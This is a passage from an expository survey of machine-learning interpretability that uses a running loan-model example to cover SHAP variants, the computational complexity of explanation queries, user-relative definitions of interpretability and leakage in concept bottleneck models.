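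The question may instead be about the world, such as whether being older makes people more likely to repay. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value would leave the distribution of the real outcome unchanged. A correct attribution for the pneumonia model would show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, even though asthma itself did not protect patients. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that ordinary training can estimate how an outcome varies with a feature, but that the effect of an intervention is harder to obtain. One of its algorithms therefore starts from a causal model of how the features and the outcome affect each other.

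A loan applicant who suspects that someone mistyped their income needs to see the record of it. An applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know how the model depends on its inputs. A government considering income support as a way to prevent defaults needs to know whether the support would actually reduce them, which an explanation of the lender's model cannot establish.

### True to the model or true to the data

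Researchers who use Shapley values disagree about how to fill in the features that v(S) treats as unknown. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a *conditional* expectation, which fills them in with values from people who share the known features. To simplify the calculation, they then suggest assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to using values from anyone. KernelSHAP normally uses this second version, called the *marginal* expectation.

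The two versions differ when features are related. Suppose age and income are linearly related with a correlation of 0.5. The expected income of a 30-year-old is then 40 instead of 50, and the expected age of someone who earns 40 is 37.5 instead of 40.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Expected score, age known | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Expected score, income known | 0.6 | 0.5 |
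| Score, both known | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attribution for age | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Attribution for income | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The conditional version makes age look twice as important as income. Someone who learns that the applicant is 30 already expects an income of 40, so learning the income afterwards adds nothing.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is right and the theory behind SHAP is mistaken. In their view, dropping a feature should mean intervening on the model's inputs, which breaks the link between the features. They think SHAP's software often gives the right answer because it uses the marginal version, which its creators considered an approximation, and that attempts to "improve" SHAP are flawed.

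The conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Suppose the lender removes age and uses the score −1.4 + 0.05 × income. The 30-year-old's score is 0.6, which is 0.5 below average, and the conditional version attributes half of that difference to age. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in health survey data. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, yet body mass index received credit because it is related to those features. The paper notes that this could help an auditor check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

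The marginal version has the opposite weakness. It tests the model on combinations that may never occur, such as Patel's example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The model's output for such a person may be arbitrary, because nothing in the training data constrained it.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They replaced each applicant's features with the average, one at a time, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal attribution is exactly the change from replacing a feature with its average. Still, an applicant who wants a better score would like to know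 that change.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended on them, and trained a linear model that tends to select one gene from each related group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to related genes that the model had ignored. A training method that spreads weight over related genes had a similar effect with marginal attributions. Neither approach identifies causes by itself, since a gene can get credit merely because it is related to one that matters.

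The dispute continued in 2026. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work and in the most popular software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) takes a position close to Chen and colleagues', recommending the conditional version for finding which features carry information about a prediction, rather than for measuring the effect of intervening on them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit with human analysts, conditional explanations made the analysts more confident but no more accurate.

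The marginal version of f is better for tracing a particular decision because it cannot attribute that decision to a feature the pipeline ignores. Its attributions need a warning when they depend on unrealistic combinations of feature values.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

A model might predict the weight of a parcel's contents from the total weight and the weight of the box. If heavy boxes are no more likely to have heavy contents, the box's weight alone doesn't help predict the weight of the contents. Yet the best formula subtracts the box's weight from the total. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*.

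Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, treat any importance that an explanation gives to a suppressor as an error. That is reasonable if the goal is to learn which features are related to the outcome, but for understanding how the model works, giving the box zero importance would be the error, because the model uses the box's weight.

Suppressors depend on relationships between features, so Clark and colleagues tested whether removing those relationships would improve explanations. *Whitening* transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. They generated 8-by-8-pixel images containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks, some on backgrounds in which neighbouring pixels were correlated. They trained three kinds of classifier and combined 16 attribution methods with five transformations. They counted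 an explanation as good if it highlighted the pixels of the shapes and not the background.

Correlated backgrounds made the explanations worse. Three related forms of whitening restored average performance almost to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds, although the benefit varied between attribution methods and classifiers. The other two transformations helped less. One of them replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict. In a mathematical analysis with two features, it was the only one of the five to remove the suppressor completely, but Clark and colleagues say this would not hold with more features. They conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection and could make explanations worse when the data contain more independent signals than features.

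Whitening also makes attributions harder to trace. The most successful forms keep one new feature for each old one, so a program can draw the attributions on the original pixel grid, but every new feature is a mixture of the old ones. If the lender whitened its data this way, with the same correlation of 0.5, the column still labelled "age" would contain 1.12 × (standardized age) − 0.30 × (standardized income). Its attribution for the 30-year-old would be −0.62, although the applicant's actual age lowers the score by only 0.4.

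## How hard it is to compute answers about a model

The lender's letter told the refused applicant how much they would have to earn to get the loan. Computing that amount takes one division with the loan model. With a large neural network, a computer might have to try so many combinations of inputs that nobody could wait for it to finish. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to compare models. It defines an *explainability query* as a question about what a model does with a given input. For a given query, one class of models is more interpretable than another if the query is computationally easier to answer for the first class. By this definition, a class of models can be more interpretable even if nobody can read the models in it.

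### Three queries on a three-variable model

Barceló and colleagues limit features and predictions to yes or no, written as 1 or 0. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" is true, where x₁ means having a permanent job, x₂ owning a home and x₃ having a guarantor. An applicant with a job and a home but no guarantor has the input (1, 1, 0) and gets the loan.

The answer to a *minimum change* query is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision. Here it is one, since losing either the job or the home would be enough.

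A *sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The smallest one here is {x₁, x₂}, because anyone with a job and a home gets the loan with or without a guarantor. The job alone isn't sufficient, because the model rejects applicants who have neither a home nor a guarantor.

The *counting* query fixes some features and counts the *completions*, or ways of filling in the rest, that the model approves. With x₁ fixed at 1, the model approves three of the four completions. If the other two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, an applicant with a job has a 75% chance of approval.

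A computer can answer all three queries by trying the eight possible inputs, but each extra feature doubles the number of inputs. With 100 features, a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 40 trillion years. The difficulty of a query therefore depends on whether the form of the model allows a faster method.

### Degrees of difficulty

A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if a polynomial-time program can solve it.

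*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take far longer. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can easily check all 44,850 pairs in a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. The hardest problems in NP are called *NP-complete*, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *coNP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check evidence for the answer "no".

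The *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, written Σ₂ᵖ, includes problems for which checking a proposed solution can be as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. For example, checking that some of an input's feature values are a sufficient reason for a neural network's decision means showing that no values of the remaining features would reverse it.

*#P* (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems whose answer is the number of solutions. A fast method for the hardest of these would also give a fast method for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

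Nobody has proved that these classes differ. If P (polynomial time) equals NP, every level of the hierarchy collapses into P, and most of the differences between models in this section disappear. The question was still open in December 2026. Anthropic had proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, the month before, but Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this result doesn't settle P versus NP.

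### Trees, linear classifiers and networks

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more interpretable than another, for a given query, if the query belongs to some complexity class for models of the first kind and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class for models of the second. They apply this definition to linear classifiers, neural networks that set negative internal variables to 0, and decision diagrams. The decision diagrams they study are like decision trees whose branches can merge, and no path tests the same feature twice.

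| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every query is at least as hard to answer for neural networks as for the other models compared, because networks can perform logical operations. An internal variable that computes 1 − x acts as "not x", and one that computes x + y − 1, set to 0 if negative, acts as "x and y". A network can therefore represent any logical formula, and queries about networks include the hardest questions about formulas.

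Trees and linear classifiers are harder to rank, because each makes a different query easier to compute. The three-variable model can show why, since it is easy to write in both forms. As a linear classifier, it approves if 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 3. As a tree, it tests x₁, then x₂, and then x₃ if the answer to x₂ is no.

To find the smallest sufficient reason in the linear version, a program ranks the features by how strongly they support the decision. For the input (1, 1, 0), x₁ contributes 2 points and x₂ contributes 1. The program fixes x₁ and sets the other features to the values that give the lowest total, which is 2, too low for approval. It then fixes x₂ as well, and the total is at least 3, which is enough. It doesn't need to try other pairs, because each feature contributes the same amount whatever the values of the others.

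This ranking doesn't work for trees, because a feature may matter on one branch and not on another. Checking a proposed set is still easy, because a program can follow every branch that the fixed features allow and test whether all the leaves give the same output. But the number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, and Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

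Trees are better for counting because every input ends at exactly one leaf. With x₁ fixed at 1, the leaf for x₂ = 1 covers two of the four completions, and the leaf for x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1 covers one, so the program adds two and one to get three. A linear classifier doesn't divide its inputs this way. Counting its approvals is as hard as counting how many selections of items fit into a knapsack with a weight limit, which is #P-complete.

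Counting completions therefore falls in the same complexity class for linear classifiers and neural networks, but partly because the classes are broad. The problem is hard for linear classifiers only when the weights have many digits. With 50 features and whole-number weights from 1 to 10, there are about 10¹⁵ completions but at most 501 different totals, and a program can tabulate how many completions lead to each total. A program can also efficiently approximate the count for any linear classifier, to any chosen precision. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for neural networks.

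The same broad classes can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer theory that treats the number of changes as a separate quantity that may be small. Under a further unproved assumption, and for networks whose weights have few digits, they show that the minimum change query is easier with 6 layers than with 36, but not whether it is easier with 6 than with 10.

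### Combining simple models

Many systems combine several models into an *ensemble* by letting them vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) find that two linear classifiers are enough to make the minimum change query NP-complete and checking a sufficient reason coNP-complete. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes as hard as it is for a neural network.

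Two linear classifiers are much harder to analyse than one because together they can require an exact total. Suppose one approves applicants whose weights add up to at least 1,000,000, the other approves those whose weights add up to at most 1,000,000, and the lender requires both to approve. Deciding whether a refused applicant could ever qualify then means deciding whether some of the weights add up to exactly 1,000,000. This is the *subset sum* problem, which is NP-complete. As with counting, the difficulty depends on the weights being large or very precise, since a program can tabulate the totals if the weights are small.

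A program can analyse a tree ensemble by picking one leaf from each tree, checking whether the chosen leaves are compatible, and recording how the ensemble votes, then repeating this for every combination of leaves. There are at most mᵏ combinations for k trees with m leaves each. Two trees with 200 leaves each have 40,000 combinations, while a hundred trees with 4 leaves each have about 10⁶⁰, although both ensembles have 400 leaves in total.

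For any fixed number of trees, Bassan and colleagues prove that four of their five queries take polynomial time: minimum change, checking a sufficient reason, counting completions, and calculating Shapley values with independent features. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is already NP-hard for a single tree. Making the trees smaller doesn't help if there are many of them, so they recommend fewer, deeper trees over many shallow ones. This suits a computer answering queries, but a person who wants to read a whole tree would rather have a shallow one.

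By this criterion, computing answers about an ensemble of neural networks is no harder than computing them about a single network, because a program can rewrite the ensemble as one network.

### Additive models

Generalized additive models have a readable curve for each feature, but this does not guarantee that queries about them are easy to answer. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty depends on how the model represents its curves and on what values the features can take.

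To find a smallest sufficient reason or a minimum change, a program ranks the features by how far each could move the score against the decision. This requires finding the highest and lowest points of every curve. If a lender groups ages into ten bins, the program reads ten values, whatever produced the curve. If age can take any value and the curve is a *spline*, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, the program can calculate those points. But if the curve comes from a neural network or from many small trees added together, finding its lowest point can be intractable.

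Binning makes some queries easier to answer for additive models, but Bassan and colleagues find that it does not help decision trees, tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks in the same way.

The pattern reverses when an auditor asks whether a feature can ever affect any decision. In a spline model with continuous features, the feature is irrelevant only if its curve is zero everywhere, which a program can check quickly. With binned features, a feature worth 0.01 points might never change a decision because no combination of the other features comes that close to the threshold. Proving that none does is coNP-complete.

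The difficulty also depends on whether the question is about a score or a decision. For additive models with binned features or splines, a program can compute Shapley values for the score in polynomial time, assuming independent features. Computing them for the yes-or-no decision is #P-complete, because the threshold makes each feature's effect depend on the others. If the features are binned, rounding the model's coefficients can make this computation tractable.

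The results so far cover models with no interactions between features. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) examine the effect of adding terms for groups of features to an additive model built from neural networks. Without these terms, a program can find the smallest sufficient reason with a number of calls to a *verifier* that grows only in proportion to the number of features. A verifier is a program that proves whether a network keeps the same prediction over a range of inputs, which is itself NP-hard. Adding the terms, even for groups of a small fixed size, makes finding the smallest sufficient reason as hard as it is for a general network.

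Refaeli and colleagues avoid this by either limiting how much the groups overlap or using a stricter definition of sufficiency. To illustrate the stricter definition, suppose two terms share the feature x₂. They contribute −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so x₂ doesn't affect the decision. The stricter definition allows x₂ to take a different value in each term, which gives a worst case of −4, so an explanation has to include x₂ unnecessarily. But it also allows the program to analyse each term separately.

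### One prediction or the whole model

A strict sufficient reason must guarantee the decision for every completion, which can make it very long. A looser version only requires the decision to stay the same with some probability, such as 75%. In the three-variable model, x₁ alone meets that requirement for the input (1, 1, 0).

Under this looser version, adding a true fact about the applicant can make an explanation worse. If someone fixes x₃ = 0 as well as x₁ = 1, the probability of approval falls from 75% to 50%, because the applicant now definitely lacks a guarantor. A program that starts with all the features and drops them one at a time may therefore stop too early, when it could have dropped two more together and still had a good explanation.

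In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) treat this and several other kinds of explanation as one task, finding a minimal set of features whose value, usually a probability, reaches a chosen threshold. They prove that the problem disappears for explanations of the whole model, which average the probability over all inputs, because this average never falls when a feature is added. In the three-variable model, it rises from about 0.81 with x₁ fixed to 0.875 with x₁ and x₃ fixed.

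Dropping features one at a time therefore works for whole-model explanations. It finds a *subset-minimal* set, from which no feature can be removed without invalidating the explanation, although a different set might be smaller. For decision trees with independent features, finding such a set takes polynomial time, whereas doing so for a single prediction is NP-hard. It takes polynomial time even for neural networks if the probabilities come from a fixed list of examples. The guarantee then covers only those examples and the mixtures the calculation uses, so it is much weaker than one about every possible input.

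Restricting an easy query to realistic inputs can also make it hard. Suppose that, in practice, everyone with a permanent job has a home or a guarantor. Then x₁ is a sufficient reason among realistic applicants, although it does not meet the strict definition. To use this fact, a program needs a way to recognise realistic applicants, often a second model. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, prove that the query is then at least as hard to answer for the original model as for the second. If the second model is a neural network, even a decision tree's sufficient reasons can become NP-hard to find.

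### Hard in the worst case

These results describe how difficulty grows in the worst case across a class of models. A single finished model has no complexity class. If a lender's network has 20 yes-or-no features, a computer can answer any of the three queries by trying all of the roughly one million possible inputs, even though the queries are intractable for networks in general. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for properties of models that better predict difficulty in practice.

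Programs can also solve many large cases of NP-hard problems. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which people can write their own explainability queries. For decision trees and some logical circuits, a computer can answer any fixed query in this language with a fixed number of calls to a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. SAT solvers are slow in the worst case, but they have worked well on tree-based models of moderate size.

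Researchers approximate the answers for larger networks. *FAME* (2026) reports sufficient reasons for a ResNet, a deep image network, on a standard set of small photographs, where exact methods become intractable. Refaeli and colleagues tested their methods on nine benchmarks and got smaller explanations than standard algorithms did, often in less time.

### Easy answers that are hard to read

A query can be easy for a computer even when its answer is useless to a person. For example, a linear classifier might approve an applicant if at least 5,000 of 10,000 features are 1. If all of an applicant's features are 1, a program can find a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason contains 5,000 features. A query may also have too many answers. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the number of subset-minimal explanations of a whole model can grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n features,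 and a program that returns one of them does not show the others.

A model can also be easy to read but hard to compute answers about. A *decision set* is a list of if-then rules with a default result if none of them applies. People can read each rule separately, and Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, count such models as fully accessible. But they prove that finding even a subset-minimal sufficient reason is intractable for decision sets with short rules. For a single tree, it takes polynomial time. An input follows only one path through a tree, but the rules of a decision set can overlap, and a program may have to consider many of them together to show that they cover every completion.

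### Which queries count

A ranking of models by this criterion depends on which queries are chosen. An auditor who wants approval rates for different groups should prefer a tree to a linear classifier with very precise weights, but the linear classifier is better for finding the shortest sufficient reason for each decision. Some queries are hard even on trees. Arenas and colleagues prove that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, an earlier query language called FOIL contains a query that is hard for that level on decision trees. They also think that no single kind of explanation suits all users.

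Barceló and colleagues present their notion of interpretability as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common beliefs about which models are interpretable. They do not claim it is the right notion, and they note that most definitions involve human judgement. Their queries also do not depend on what the features mean.

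## Definitions that depend on who is inspecting

A computer takes the same number of steps to answer a query about a loan model whether an auditor or an applicant asks it, but the answer may be useful to only one of them. Many researchers therefore think that a model can be interpretable only to particular people for a particular purpose. Araújo, Maia and Pedrini (2025) report in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* that Zhou and Danks take this view. Engineers, users and the people a model affects have different goals, and Zhou and Danks want researchers to measure interpretability against those goals.

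### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They had no formal definition of an explanation, so they proposed using experiments to find out what counts as understandable and described three levels of evaluation.

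*Application-grounded* evaluation studies people doing the real task. To test whether a model's explanations help doctors, researchers have doctors use the explanations while making diagnoses and see whether the doctors catch more errors. Researchers can also compare the model's explanations with ones that other people wrote. This kind of evaluation is the most direct test of whether an explanation serves its purpose, but it takes a lot of experts' time, and the result may not apply to other tasks.

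*Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks, which members of the public can often do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Slack and colleagues' worksheets are an example. Such experiments show whether people can follow a model or an explanation, but not whether doing so helps them make decisions. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, seeing two coefficients helped people predict the model's output but not correct its errors.

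*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead measure a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree. They can compare thousands of models this way, but the comparison is only as good as the proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level suits kinds of models that experiments with people have already validated. The complexity classes of Barceló and colleagues are also a proxy, so they need similar validation before anyone uses them to predict what people will understand.

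Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the best proxy to depend on the task. A doctor at a bedside has much less time than a scientist studying a large dataset. Someone looking for bias needs the general pattern, while a refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision. To find out which differences matter, they imagine a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well people did that task with that method. They admit that filling in the table would be expensive, because each cell would require its own experiment.

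### Two routes to the same answer

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (January 2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a formal definition of interpretability that includes the user. They object that existing definitions don't explain how to test a model for interpretability or how to design a model that has it. They build their definition from *symmetries*, properties that stay the same when something else changes.

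Their starting point is *inference equivariance*, a formal version of the idea that a user can predict what a model will do. Take the loan model written in principal components, and a loan officer who thinks in years and thousands. The applicant with the inputs −1.06 and −0.35 gets the output 1. There are two ways to get from these inputs to a decision in the officer's own terms:

- Translate the inputs into "age 30, income 40", and let the officer predict the decision.
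- Run the model, and translate its output of 1 into "approved".

The model is inference equivariant for this officer if both routes give the same answer for every applicant. In symbols,

m(τ_in(x)) = τ_out(f(x)) for every input x

where f is the model, m is the rule in the officer's head, and τ_in and τ_out are the translations of the input and the output.

An officer who calculates the original score will always predict the model's decision correctly. Another officer might expect an approval when age and income add up to at least 70, and a rejection otherwise. That rule works for this applicant but fails for a 20-year-old with an income of 45, who scores 0.05 and gets the loan.

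The second officer's mistake doesn't make the model uninterpretable. Barbiero and colleagues represent a user by a *hypothesis space*, the set of all rules the user can reason with. They require only that some rule in this set match the model.

### Why matching answers are not enough

Barbiero and colleagues consider inference equivariance necessary but not sufficient, and add a condition for each of three problems with it.

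One problem is that nobody can check every input. A picture of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. *Information invariance* requires a much smaller summary Z of the input X that keeps everything relevant to the output Y:

I(Y; X | Z) = 0

The left side is how much information the full input still gives about the output once someone knows the summary. If three yes-or-no facts about the picture determine the output, a user has only eight cases to check. Barbiero and colleagues reject attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP as a way to make checking manageable, because these methods work with the original inputs and don't guarantee that such a summary exists. Even when the condition holds, the user still has to trust the step that turns 100 pixels into three facts.

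A bad translation can also make any model pass. Suppose a program describes each applicant to the officer as "promising" if the model approves them and "unpromising" if it doesn't. The officer can then predict every decision without learning anything about the model. *Concept closure invariance* rules this out by requiring translations to preserve meaning. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of words and all the objects they fit. Translating "black" as the French "noir" preserves meaning because both words fit the same objects, but translating it as "un" does not. "Promising" fails because the applicants an officer would call promising are not exactly those the model approves. A decision tree that tests single pixels also fails, since a pixel's brightness isn't a concept people use.

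A user may still predict a model's outputs without understanding how it behaves. *Structural invariance* requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about, such as a weighted sum. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is likely to be 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A lender might use such a model to flag applications that lack exactly one of two income documents.

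In one example, a model flags applications that are missing exactly one of two documents, and a student who can reason only with weighted sums tries to understand it. No weighted sum can match the model, because if each missing document adds enough points to flag an application, two missing documents add even more. A researcher who can also use a term that applies only when both documents are missing can match it with a score of 1 point for each missing document, minus 2 if both are missing. The same model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

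### Three premises that can be measured

Five months later, several of the same researchers published a revised theory. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, begin by describing the user, who may be an expert, a group of people or even another AI system. They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. For such a user, a model is interpretable if it satisfies three premises:

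- The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
- The concepts determine the output, so nothing else can change it.
- The model combines the concepts in a way the user can reason about, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

Each premise is expressed as a quantity that is zero when the premise holds. A developer can penalise violations during training or choose an architecture that makes them impossible. A penalty makes the premises hold only approximately, and only for data like the training examples.

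To meet the concept premise, a model must rank things in the same order as the user. If the user thinks one apple is larger than another, the model must give that apple a higher score for "size", but the scores themselves don't have to match the user's. In one experiment, Barbiero and colleagues coloured a handwritten digit in ever stronger shades of red and tested three models that handle both images and text. The models disagreed about most pairs of images and often got the order wrong. For two of them, the answer could depend on which image came first. Moondream2 did worst, but its internal variables still contained the right information. The researchers used these variables to match each test image to the most similar image in a sorted series, and recovered the order perfectly.

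To test whether concepts determine the output, a program compares how the output and the concepts respond to small changes in the input. Suppose the lender adds 0.5 × p to the loan model's score, where p is a standardized number derived from the applicant's postcode, and the officer's only concepts are age and income. With standardized age and income, the weights are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5. For a single score, the violation is the share of the squared weights that lies outside the concepts:

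0.5² / (0.4² + 1.0² + 0.5²) = 0.18

If age is in years and income is in thousands, their weights are 0.04 and 0.05, and the violation rises to 0.98 even though every applicant gets the same score as before. A violation of zero means the same thing in any units, but other values are hard to compare between models unless their inputs are on similar scales.

The test for the third premise depends on what kind of rule the user can follow. For a user who can reason with straight lines, the output at any point must equal the average of the outputs at two points equally far on either side of it. A 30-year-old with an income of 30 scores −0.3, and one with an income of 50 scores 0.7. The average is 0.2, which is the score for a 30-year-old with an income of 40. The loan model therefore satisfies the premise if its output is the score, but narrowly fails if its output is the probability of repayment,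 because the logistic function is curved.

### Concept scores that carry extra information

*Concept bottleneck models* are designed to meet the concept premises. A neural network first scores the input on several named concepts, and a second, usually simple, model predicts the output from those scores alone. To identify a bird, for example, the network might score "black wings" and "medium-sized". A user can correct a score and see how the prediction changes.

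A correct concept score can still contain information that its name doesn't cover. This is called *leakage*. Suppose a lender trains such a model on letters from 100 past borrowers, using the single concept "permanent job". Half of them had a permanent job. Of those 50 people, 25 repaid, and none of the others did. The network gives these scores:

| Borrowers | Permanent job | Repaid | Concept score |
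|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | yes | yes | 0.9 |
| 25 | yes | no | 0.7 |
| 50 | no | no | 0.1 |

If any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", the network is right about everyone's job. But its scores also reflect something else in the letters, so a score of 0.9 rather than 0.7 indicates that the applicant repaid. A second model that approves applicants who score 0.8 or more gets all 100 cases right. A loan officer who sees only "permanent job: yes" can't tell why it approves one applicant and refuses another.

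*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict that a person is male. The paper points out that this kind of leakage is difficult to detect because it needn't reduce accuracy.

A common measure comes from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). In the form that Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) use in *CBM-Bench*, the leakage of concept i is

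max(0, [I(cᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ*; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome y before anyone knows the concept. I(cᵢ; y) is how much of that uncertainty the model's score removes, and I(cᵢ*; y) is how much the true label removes. In the lender's example, knowing whether someone has a permanent job removes 38% of the uncertainty about repayment, while the score removes all of it. The leakage is therefore 0.62.

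Real models usually leak less than this on average. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.10 and 0.11 for two variants, CEM and ProbCBM, each from a single training run. A fourth model, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts.

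Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the leakage in the lender's example. Alshami and colleagues found that models with yes-or-no scores leak less than models with continuous ones, but are often less accurate and harder to train. Another remedy is to train the second model on the true labels, so it never learns to use the difference between 0.7 and 0.9.

Leakage also affects how a model responds when a user corrects a score. Suppose an officer confirms that a refused applicant has a permanent job and changes the score from 0.7 to 1. The model now approves the loan, although the officer has only confirmed what the model already had right. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses such corrections as a test. If replacing the scores with the true values makes predictions worse, the model must have relied on leaked information.

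*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are rarely complete. For instance, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if the list omits "scales". In the lender's example, a model limited to the true labels could get at most 75 of the 100 cases right. The paper also shows that a leaky model can still respond well to corrections if its training includes cases where all the concepts are correct.

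The argument about accuracy is convincing. But Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the list is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. That doesn't seem true of the lender's model. If it used only the true labels, it would treat everyone with a permanent job alike, and the concept would fully explain each decision. The missing concepts would make the model less accurate but no harder to understand.

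The leaky model also exposes a gap in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. The leaky model satisfies all three premises as the theory measures them, because it ranks everyone with a permanent job above everyone without one, its output depends only on the concept score, and the second model is a simple threshold. It does fail the January definition if the officer's concept is simply yes or no. Two applicants whose inputs both translate to "permanent job: yes" can get different decisions, and no rule in the officer's head could predict both.

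### Who decides what the user can do

The formal definitions need a description of the user, but neither theory includes a method for getting one. Barbiero and colleagues state that the properties of the user's hypothesis space "are assumed to be given". In their student example, the model with two missing documents has only four possible inputs, so a real student could memorise all four answers in a minute. The model is uninterpretable for their student only because the researchers assumed that the student can reason only with weighted sums.

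The assumption can also overestimate users, because a person who can reason with weighted sums may still make mistakes when applying them, as many of Slack and colleagues' participants did. The definition requires a suitable rule to exist in the user's hypothesis space, but it doesn't require the user to find that rule or apply it correctly.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* separates questions that researchers can answer by calculation, once the premises are fixed, from those that need user studies. Researchers need user studies to choose the premises and to test whether people can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the calculations are functionally-grounded evaluations, so they are good evidence about people only if experiments have shown that the premises describe those people well.

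People can also dispute translations. Two loan officers may disagree about whether a series of one-year contracts counts as a "stable job". A model that matches one officer's meaning will violate the concept premise for the other, and the theory doesn't determine whose meaning should count. This is less of a problem for "age over 60" than for "creditworthy", the kind of concept a lender most wants to use.

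A more general objection is that a definition relative to users cannot show that a model is interpretable without reference to a user. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy has argued that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. Barbiero and colleagues reply that their definition is universal because it includes the user as a variable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* compares changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but equally consistent geometry.

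This reply answers Murphy's objection but doesn't help a regulator who wants one list of approved models. The regulator would have to name an audience, such as trained loan officers with ten minutes per case, and test each model with them. A model with a billion parameters would fail with any human audience, since nobody can work through that many. For models of moderate size, the result could depend on the audience, and a lender would have good reason to prefer statisticians.

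It is also unclear whether the list of conditions is complete. *The Standard Interpretable Model* names this as an open problem.

### A definition based on the form of the model

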